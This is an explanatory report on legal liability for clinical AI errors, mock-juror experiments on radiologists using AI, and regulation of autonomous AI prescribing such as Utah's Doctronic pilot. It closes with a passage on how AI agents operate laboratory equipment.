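Now suppose the software had correctly recommended a lower dose, but the GP rejected the advice and left the dose unchanged, and the patient had the same bleed as in the first case. The company has done nothing wrong, and its recommendation is evidence that the GP had a warning. This time she has nobody to share the blame with unless the practice contributed, for example by giving her software that raised so many false alarms that she learned to ignore it.

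Even so, Berz does not think that rejecting correct advice amounts to negligence. She argues that a duty to follow the advice can arise only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice has to explain why. A reason specific to the patient would be enough, but general unease about AI would not. Berz is proposing how courts should apply existing law, and no court has adopted her test.

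In the third case, the GP follows correct advice and lowers the dose, but the patient has a stroke. Usually nobody is liable, since a sensible treatment can still go badly. The main exception concerns consent. A doctor who fails to mention an important risk may be liable even for sound treatment if the patient would otherwise have chosen differently.

The remaining possibility is that the GP rejects the software's wrong recommendation to increase the dose. If the patient stays well, there is no harm to claim for. But the GP's alternative may also be unsafe. If she stops the warfarin altogether and the patient has a stroke, a court would judge that decision much as it would have without the software. The company's mistake would be irrelevant because nobody acted on it.

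The clinician could therefore face a claim whether she follows wrong advice or rejects right advice, and at the time of the decision she doesn't know whether the advice is right. She can, however, control how carefully she decides and what she records.

Missing records can weaken a defendant's case. Berz describes *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to make the noise measurements that the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the defendant had no duty to keep a telephone log, and the court did not hold its absence against the defendant. A hospital that deletes an AI recommendation it had a duty to keep would be closer to the employer in *Keefe*. Berz thinks the records should cover both the software's output and how the clinician weighed it.

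### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Few of these questions have reached a judge. Phillips (2026) notes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that there is no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers are unsure what standard they have to meet. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court and stay out of the public record. The shortage of judgments therefore doesn't show that patients aren't bringing claims.

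Bernstein, Baird and colleagues have tried to fill the gap with experiments on mock jurors. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 adults read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

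| What participants read | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed much more harshly if AI had found it than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI missed it too, this did not significantly help the radiologist. Using AI therefore created a legal risk for the radiologist, with little benefit unless jurors were told how often the AI was wrong.

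The error rate participants saw depended on whether the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it, they learned that 1% of the scans it cleared contained an abnormality. This made the case look like one that even a very good reader would miss, and only about a third of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had found the bleed, they learned that half of its positive findings were false alarms, and support for the patient fell to slightly below the level without AI.

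The second result is odd. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, a flag still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. The participants seem to have taken the figure as a sign that the AI was unreliable. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein similarly suggests that people tend to regard AI as magic, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

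The error rates had a smaller effect in the cancer case. Each group had only about 135 people, so differences of six or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Quoting an error rate may not always help the defence.

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and worsens bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same conclusion each time.

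In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the patient after the single read and 52.9% after the double read, although the radiologist made the same mistake with the same consequences in both versions. The lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist who used no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The double read seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the software.

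This gives hospitals a legal reason, as well as clinical ones, to have radiologists answer before the AI, though doing so takes some time. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers also expect double reading to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias. The experiment did not test this, and the trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy when clinicians answered before the AI. The experiment also did not show whether a double read protects a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

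A third set of experiments, two studies in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested how people respond when hospital care causes harm. According to a summary by the Institute of Metabolic Science at Cambridge, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI had been involved than when only a physician had. They reacted less strongly if the physician seemed to be working actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

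The studies measured how people react to a description of oversight, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether its own oversight works. A hospital might conclude from them that it should make its physicians' oversight visible, but visible oversight can still be ineffective, because automation bias can affect even a physician who sincerely reviews each recommendation.

None of these experiments reproduces a trial. Real jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides, see the scan and discuss the case before they vote. The mock jurors decided alone after reading a short text, which presented the radiologist's mistake as a fact, although lawyers might dispute it in court. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often patients would win. The comparisons between versions are more useful, because only one detail changed, but a long trial could weaken or strengthen the effect of that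 detail. The results also matter less in England, where judges decide medical negligence cases without a jury.

They may still affect what doctors do long before a trial. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects them to order more follow-up tests, which would cause patients anxiety and discomfort and cost everyone money. If he is right, fear of liability would make clinicians less willing to correct the AI's false alarms, which is one of the main purposes of their review.

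### The United Kingdom

The Taskforce's statement covers unintended harms under the private law of England and Wales. It does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes from the statement that the *Bolam* test still applies in clinical cases.

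An AI system is not a legal person, so a hospital can't be liable for its negligence as an employer is for an employee's. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a hospital can still be liable when a person uses AI negligently. The final statement also covers duties that an organisation cannot pass on, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If AI causes a harm that the hospital had a duty to protect against, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose the AI carefully.

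Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that cannot escape liability by blaming the developer but may seek a contribution from it. The trust would pay the patient first and pursue the developer afterwards. This could help patients a great deal, because they might not have to work out whether the doctor, the IT department or the developer was at fault. No court has yet tested this reasoning on medical AI.

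Doctors can also be liable for not using AI. The Taskforce warns professionals of this risk if a competent colleague would have used it. English courts have criticised doctors for similar omissions. Berz cites *Marriott*, in which the judges found it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests when there was a small chance of serious harm. But she does not think better average accuracy is enough to create a duty to use AI. A program that is more accurate than the average doctor may be no more accurate than the doctor in question, and it may do worse on types of patients who are rare in its training data.

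A developer's liability depends partly on what its system does. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A GP who enters a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot may therefore find it harder to share liability with the developer than one who uses a product sold for diagnosis.

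Product liability offers little help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it was designed for physical goods. The Taskforce thinks the Act covers AI built into a physical product but generally not standalone software. A patient might therefore have a claim if a faulty algorithm came inside a CT scanner, but not if the hospital had downloaded the same algorithm separately.

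Medical Protection argues that clinicians will become "liability sinks" as a result, paying for mistakes made by software they don't control and may barely understand. It wants Parliament to treat AI systems as products under strict liability, so that developers, manufacturers and suppliers pay when a defect causes harm. In its view, this would make developers more careful, doctors more willing to use AI, and claims cheaper for the NHS and for clinicians who pay for their own cover.

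Medical Protection has a financial interest in this, because it helps its members with negligence claims and would presumably save money if companies paid more of them. Its examples are invented cases rather than real claims, and it says that claims may take years to appear. The 1987 Act does have a gap, but nobody knows how many doctors have paid for a developer's mistake.

Some official answers may come soon. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing product liability and is expected to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026. The medicines regulator is also asking who should be liable when AI is involved. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, was still drafting its guidance on AI liability in June 2026, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

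### The European Union

The EU has separate laws on AI safety and on who pays when AI causes harm, and the AI Act is a safety law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

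These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) observes that Article 14 gives little practical guidance on making oversight effective. It describes a hypothetical clinic that introduces accurate, fast software and tells its physicians to check the output instead of assessing patients fully. Since checking takes less time, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. The physicians soon accept almost all of the software's output. The clinic can say that a human oversaw each decision, but the physician has become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's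 term for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes.

In such a case, the physician or the patient might be able to use Article 26 to argue that the clinic had assigned people to oversee the software without giving them the support to do it. The Act does not provide for compensation, but national law may. Berz notes that German law allows damages when somebody breaks a law meant to protect the injured person, so a patient there might rely on the clinic's breach of the Act. The patient would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

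The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with how long claims take. In Medical Protection's X-ray case, the cancer was found six months after the scan, and a claim would come later. A hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum could have deleted the record of what the software showed before the family asked for it. Hospitals would be wise to keep the logs for as long as a patient can sue.

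The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Medical Protection's report describes the main changes. Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a device or alone. Manufacturers can be liable for unsafe updates and for the behaviour of systems that continue to learn, and they can't avoid liability by contract.

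The directive also makes defects easier to prove. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, a court may presume either point if it is at least probable. The X-ray patient's family would not need to explain what went wrong inside the software. They would need to show more than a single wrong answer, but if they showed that the software had missed many similar tumours, the company might have to prove that it was not defective.

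Hospitals could also become liable under the directive if they make substantial changes to a product. A hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own patients' data might take on a manufacturer's liability. It should settle the question of liability with the vendor before retraining.

The directive supplements negligence law, so a patient can still sue the doctor. A doctor who ignored obvious signs that the software was wrong would have little reason to expect the vendor to pay all the damages. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal.

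The new rules will also make liability differ within the United Kingdom. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 because of the post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then sue the maker of defective diagnostic software under strict liability, while a patient in Liverpool harmed by the same software would probably have to prove negligence.

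### The United States

Malpractice law in the United States varies between states, but the general test resembles the English one. The *Nature Health* participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. This standard changes as practice changes. If most radiologists adopt an AI tool, a patient's lawyer can argue that a radiologist who worked without it fell below the standard. Until then, a radiologist who follows unusual AI advice may find it harder to defend that decision than one who follows custom.

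The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds physicians responsible for how they respond to AI recommendations. Physicians are expected to be able to explain why they followed or rejected the advice. The guidance concerns professional discipline, not compensation, but a patient's lawyer could well use it as evidence of what a careful doctor does.

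The AMA's proposed legal protection for physicians who decline to follow AI would cover the doctors the mock jurors judged most harshly, those who reject correct advice. But protecting every such doctor would go too far. The GP who keeps a patient on too much warfarin for no good reason harms her just as much with or without the software, and she should not lose her claim because the GP also ignored a warning. Protection makes more sense for doctors who can reasonably explain why they rejected the advice, and ordinary negligence law should already protect them.

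### Should clinicians keep the liability?

The best argument for leaving liability with clinicians is that they are often the last people who can prevent the harm. The warfarin patient's GP knew about the diarrhoea and vomiting, and could have paused before raising the dose. If she could pass any claim for the harm to the software company, she would have less reason to pause. Better protection for doctors might therefore make automation bias worse, although nobody has tested this.

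Phillips makes a different case for keeping negligence at the centre of the system. A court can look at everyone involved, including the doctor, the hospital staff who bought the tool and a manufacturer that exaggerated how well it works, and divide the blame according to what each did. Patients also need somebody they can sue. A software company may be abroad or insolvent, while doctors and hospitals are nearby and usually have insurance or state cover.

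The case for moving part of the liability away from clinicians starts with what they can't control. Dr A could look at one X-ray, but only the company could test the software on thousands of them, and only the hospital could decide how many X-rays Dr A had to read that day. Making a doctor pay for a fault she could not have found gives nobody a better reason to find it, whereas a company that has to pay has a reason to test more, and a hospital that has to pay has a reason to buy carefully and leave time for review. This is the most persuasive part of the liability-sink argument, and it fits the earlier evidence that clinicians are badly placed to discover general faults in software.

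Strict liability also has risks. Companies might raise their prices or avoid hospitals that treat unusual patients. They might also write instructions that tell clinicians to verify everything, so that any harm looks like the user's mistake. Medical Protection expects clearer liability to make doctors use AI more. That is plausible, since US physicians ranked clear liability first among the changes that would increase their trust, but more use helps only if the tools are good.

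Contracts can override much of the law on how liability is shared. Suppose a hospital pays a patient £1 million and a court finds the vendor 40% responsible. The hospital could normally recover £400,000 from the vendor. If its contract limits the vendor's liability to £50,000, the hospital may have to bear the other £350,000. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports Medical Protection's warning that AI providers sometimes include clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility. A small practice has little power to negotiate these terms, so legislation or a standard national contract might help it more than again reminding doctors to be careful.

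For patients treated in hospital, the Taskforce's approach seems the most workable. The hospital compensates the patient, then recovers the money from the vendor if the software was at fault. This spares the patient from having to find out how the software works and gives the hospital a reason to ask before buying it. The clinician would still be responsible for what she could reasonably have known about her patient. The approach works less well for small practices, which may lack both the expertise to check a product and the money to pursue a claim against its maker.

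Some patients would get nothing under any of these rules. For example, a patient may lose a kidney because a careful doctor followed a well-tested tool that made one of its expected mistakes. The doctor behaved reasonably, the hospital chose sensibly, and the product is as safe as its maker promised. Berz suggests that legislators consider *no-fault compensation* in limited areas where it is systematically impractical to establish who was responsible. Such a scheme pays patients without proof that anyone was careless. It would also need another way to make companies and hospitals prevent mistakes, such as charging higher contributions to those whose tools harm more patients.

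## When may an AI act on a patient without a clinician's approval?

Whether a clinician must approve an AI's decision depends on the task, and hospitals and regulators have to settle this before any question of liability for harm arises. A clinic that let software adjust blood-pressure tablets, for example, would have to decide which patients qualify (perhaps adults with healthy kidneys) and what the software may change (the dose of two named drugs, one step at a time). It would also have to decide what makes the software stop or call a clinician, such as a very low reading or a patient fainting, and who checks how the patients are doing. If the clinic leaves any of this vague, the software will have more freedom than anyone intended.

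### Insulin doses within a clinician's plan

UpDoc, an app the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Under the terms of use in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, patients need a prescription, and people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and the safety instructions for blood sugar that is too high or too low but not yet an emergency. The patient types or speaks their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule.

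Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 10 units of insulin a night. Her rule adds 2 units whenever the average morning reading over three days is above 130 mg/dL, up to a maximum of 40 units. If the patient averages 150, the app tells him to take 12 units, a dose the clinician has approved only through her rule. Once the dose reaches 40 units, the app can't raise it further, and she has to decide what to do next. The system can also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to Gupta's column in Hindustan Times.

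UpDoc talks to patients through a language model, which the law firm McGuireWoods describes as a module that collects data, while the software carries out the clinician's plan. Keeping the language model apart from the dosing engine seems to make regulatory clearance easier, according to Digital Health Insights. It is also a sensible safeguard, because the language model can't directly invent a dose, though it could still pass on a wrong number. If the patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150, the dosing engine will follow its rule and calculate an increase he doesn't need. Reading the number back to him would catch most such mistakes.

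The FDA's summary lists no clinical study. The company showed that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing product, and submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. This is reasonable evidence that the app applies a clinician's rule properly, but it doesn't show whether patients who use the app have better-controlled diabetes or fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

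The FDA also approved some future changes in advance. The company may update the highest dose that clinicians can set, change how many readings go into an average, and redefine which symptoms count as signs of low blood sugar. It must run tests and notify users, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. But a change to the symptom list could alter when the app stops. A clinician who prescribed UpDoc in January should therefore check in June that the limits she relied on still work the same way.

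### Prescription renewals in Utah

The patient's own clinician sets UpDoc's limits, but in Utah a state office and a company, Doctronic, wrote one set of limits for everybody. Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

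A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database, and refers the case to a physician if the dose has changed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests they should have had. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Complex or conflicting cases go to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

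The agreement covers 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out warfarin, the drug in Medical Protection's bleeding case, but includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which also prevent clots and can cause serious bleeding. It also includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. So some of the renewals classed as routine carry much more risk than others. Utah has since removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board.

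Physicians' review of the renewals becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one has a human in the loop. In phase two, a patient may have taken the drug for days before a physician looks at the case.

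The agreement counts patients across all the drugs together. If each patient renewed one prescription, 1,250 patients would provide an average of six to seven reviews per drug. Most would probably be for common drugs such as statins, so flecainide might reach phase three before a physician had checked any of its renewals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be much safer, but it isn't in the signed agreement.

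The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum results for moving to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the company must show "consistent safety" first, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement.

### The first five months

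Published results cover the first five months of phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they would mean:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
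| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| **AI referred the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician thought the referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought it was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved cases if they had checked those too.

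The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its software had collected. If the software's questions did not cover a new rash, the reviewing physician might have no reason to suspect one. Automation bias could also have made physicians more likely to agree with the software. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, which should help if the evaluators talk to patients as well as read the software's notes.

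About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. This is mildly reassuring, but the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and the company might never learn that a patient went to hospital with a bleed.

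The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if needed and look for new problems. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when that review ends or comes too late to stop a prescription.

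Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The agreement was due to run until late October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Meanwhile, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that two other companies in the state's programme, August AI and Nolla Health, are moving into refills for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription would be a larger step than a renewal, because no clinician would have already chosen the drug for that patient.

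### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must allow the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

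A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug to a doctor and shows her the readings and guideline behind the suggestion might qualify for the exemption. UpDoc can't, because it gives instructions to patients. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a clinician often won't notice a mistake even when she has the information to find it, so her ability to check a recommendation may protect patients less than the exemption assumes.

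This exemption seems unlikely to cover Doctronic's renewals once they go to pharmacies without a physician's approval. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, and told Politico that the pilot was outside its remit. States license people to practise medicine and the FDA regulates products, so software that makes a prescriber's decision could escape proper review by both. Doctronic's system decides for itself whether to renew a drug but did not go through federal review, even though UpDoc, which follows a rule that the patient's clinician wrote, did.

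Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have required data on prescription renewals before the launch. The company's main evidence came from 500 telehealth consultations and concerned diagnosis and treatment plans. Agreement with doctors on those is weak evidence that the software can recognize when a patient should stop taking a heart drug. Bressman also wants a licensing system for AI, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah is considering a similar system, in which software would pass an FDA evaluation and then complete a "digital residency" under state supervision.

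### When there aren't enough clinicians

The best argument for removing approval is that waiting for a clinician also harms patients. Paul Testa, the chief medical information officer at NYU Langone Health, thinks software could adjust blood-pressure drugs by itself. He told Katie Adams that patients can take six to nine months to reach their target, largely because each small change requires another contact with the clinic. The steps follow established guidelines, and home readings provide objective data. Testa also thinks screening for diabetic eye disease no longer needs a person to interpret the images. He puts the US screening rate at about 15% and argues that full automation could bring it close to 100%. His colleague Devin Mann adds that there are far too few clinicians to give all the lifestyle counselling that guidelines recommend.

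Doctronic's founders make the same argument about renewals. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they call the status quo "the biggest risk" and attribute 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Co-founder Matt Pavelle blames about 30% of the problem on difficulty getting a prescription. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many deaths the software would prevent, and Utah does not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

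Opponents reply that a renewal can reveal a new problem. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it. This is a good reason to refer such patients to a clinician, but a weaker reason to require approval for everyone, because many renewals involve no such conversation. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that renewal requests by email add unpaid work to an already crushing administrative load. The AI's review should be compared with the review that busy clinicians actually do, which may be less thorough than the one the board describes.

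Blood-pressure treatment seems a better candidate for autonomy than prescription renewals because software can measure the effect of its decisions. If it raises a dose too far, the next readings should show this, and it can reverse the change. A mistaken renewal may produce no signal until the patient falls ill. But some blood-pressure drugs can affect the kidneys or raise potassium to dangerous levels. Home readings don't show this, so the software would still need blood tests and a rule that stops it when they are overdue.

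Where specialists are scarce, requiring a clinician's review may leave some patients with no result. Brown and Yamoah, in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), argue that human override should be a structural requirement even there. They discuss tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, a chest X-ray program that clinics can use without a trained reader on site. An early validation found an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning the program would score a random person with tuberculosis higher than a random person without it 84% of the time. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients don't learn that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. They find similar gaps in Zambia's eye and tuberculosis screening, and in Ghana, where phone chatbots advise people on whether to seek care.

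In a clinic without a radiologist, requiring one to approve every X-ray would defeat the purpose of the software. But the clinic can still give patients a right to review without having a clinician review everyone. In tuberculosis screening, people with a positive result go on to further tests, which can correct a false alarm. Someone with a false negative may go home and infect others. A clinic could therefore focus its scarce staff on catching false negatives, the more dangerous mistake, by offering a sputum test to anyone with a persistent cough, whatever the software found, and letting a health worker request a remote reading of a doubtful X-ray.

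The shortage of clinicians also doesn't justify a permanently lower standard for poor patients. Gupta argues that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor, and should expand clinical uses only after testing them on Indian patients. A program that no clinician reviews may be better than nothing today, but a government that treats it as a full replacement for clinicians will have less reason to train the specialists it lacks.

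### What would justify removing approval?

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that software should earn authority in stages. It would first only flag problems, then make recommendations that people review, and finally act within a clearly defined task under continued supervision. The order is sensible, but a regulator still needs to know what evidence justifies moving a system from the second stage to the third.

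An AI's agreement with physicians is not enough evidence that it can act without approval, because physicians can miss the same problems. The best evidence would come from a randomised trial of prescription renewals with three groups: one using the ordinary system, one using the AI with a physician's prior approval, and one in which the AI acts first and a physician reviews its decisions later. Researchers would count days without medicine, drug reactions and hospital admissions. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether prior approval prevents harm or mostly adds delay, and comparing both with the ordinary system would show whether the AI helps at all. The trial would have to be large, because serious harm from a renewal is presumably rare.

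A regulator should also test the rules that make the software stop. Actors posing as patients could report taking apixaban and noticing black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. If the software renews the drug anyway, a high agreement rate on ordinary cases does little to show that it is safe. Clinicians could separately interview a sample of real patients to find out what the software failed to ask.

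Any permission should be limited to a particular version, task and list of drugs. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the original received. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered many of its referrals too cautious. Utah's officials say they are in no hurry to do this. They are right to be careful, because a change that removes some of the 87 unnecessary referrals in every 1,000 requests could also approve renewals for patients who need to see a doctor.

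### What can the patient appeal to?

A patient using UpDoc can go back to the clinician who wrote the plan. Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with AI, and they can ask for a physician at any point during the renewal. They can also complain to the state office or sue, because the agreement leaves their legal remedies intact. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. This makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will be paid, but the agreement doesn't require insurance.

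Other parts of the agreement make an appeal harder. A prescription may name as prescriber a Doctronic clinician who has never dealt with the patient, and the state has agreed not to discipline that clinician merely for being named. The agreement also waives a telehealth rule that would have required the AI to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promises to log every decision, and other laws may give patients access, but anyone challenging a renewal should not have to work out which law lets them see the log. Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. Utah has since listed changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability.

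Appeals also work only for patients who know that something went wrong. A patient whose renewal should have been refused receives the usual tablets and has no reason to complain. Utah's monthly samples could find some of these cases. A clinic without a doctor should at least tell patients that software made the decision and give them the name of someone who can change it, even if that person works at a hospital several hours away.

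## How do AI agents operate laboratory equipment, and what stops them?

A prescription renewed by software has no effect until a pharmacist fills it and the patient takes a tablet, but a laboratory heater responds to an agent's command within seconds, often with nobody in the room. Laboratories therefore need most of their safeguards in place before the agent starts work.

### From a request to a measurement

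Suppose a biologist wants to measure the protein in eight samples. A common method, the BCA assay, uses a reagent that turns a deeper purple the more protein there is. A liquid-handling robot mixes the reagent with each sample on a plastic plate, a heater keeps the plate at 37 °C for half an hour, and a plate reader measures how much light each sample absorbs. These devices may come from different manufacturers, each with its own programming interface, and specialists can take weeks or months to connect them.

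Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wants to shorten this to hours or minutes with its *Model Hardware Standard* (MHS). It began the project with the Janelia Research Campus, a US research institute, and opened a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Under the standard, each device has a *driver*, a program that translates between the device and a computer. Every driver accepts the same commands, such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). Each driver also produces a *reference file* that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

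To carry out the biologist's request, the agent might first divide the assay into steps, one of which is to warm the plate. It checks the heater's reference file and finds that the heater accepts settings from 20 to 70 °C. It sends a write command for 37 °C, which the driver translates into the heater's own code. The agent then sends read commands until the temperature reaches 37 °C, waits thirty minutes and has a robotic arm carry the plate to the reader. The reader returns eight light measurements. The agent compares them with measurements of solutions whose protein concentrations are known, calculates the unknown concentrations and gives the biologist the results in a table.

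Much of the information in the reference file comes from the device's users, who write it in ordinary language or answer an agent's questions. They can include facts that software can't easily discover, such as the weight of a robotic arm, which until now may have been in a paper manual or a technician's memory. But the file leaves out whatever nobody thought to mention. If the heater runs two degrees hotter than its display shows and only one technician knows this, the agent will see 37 °C and continue, although the heater is at 39 °C.

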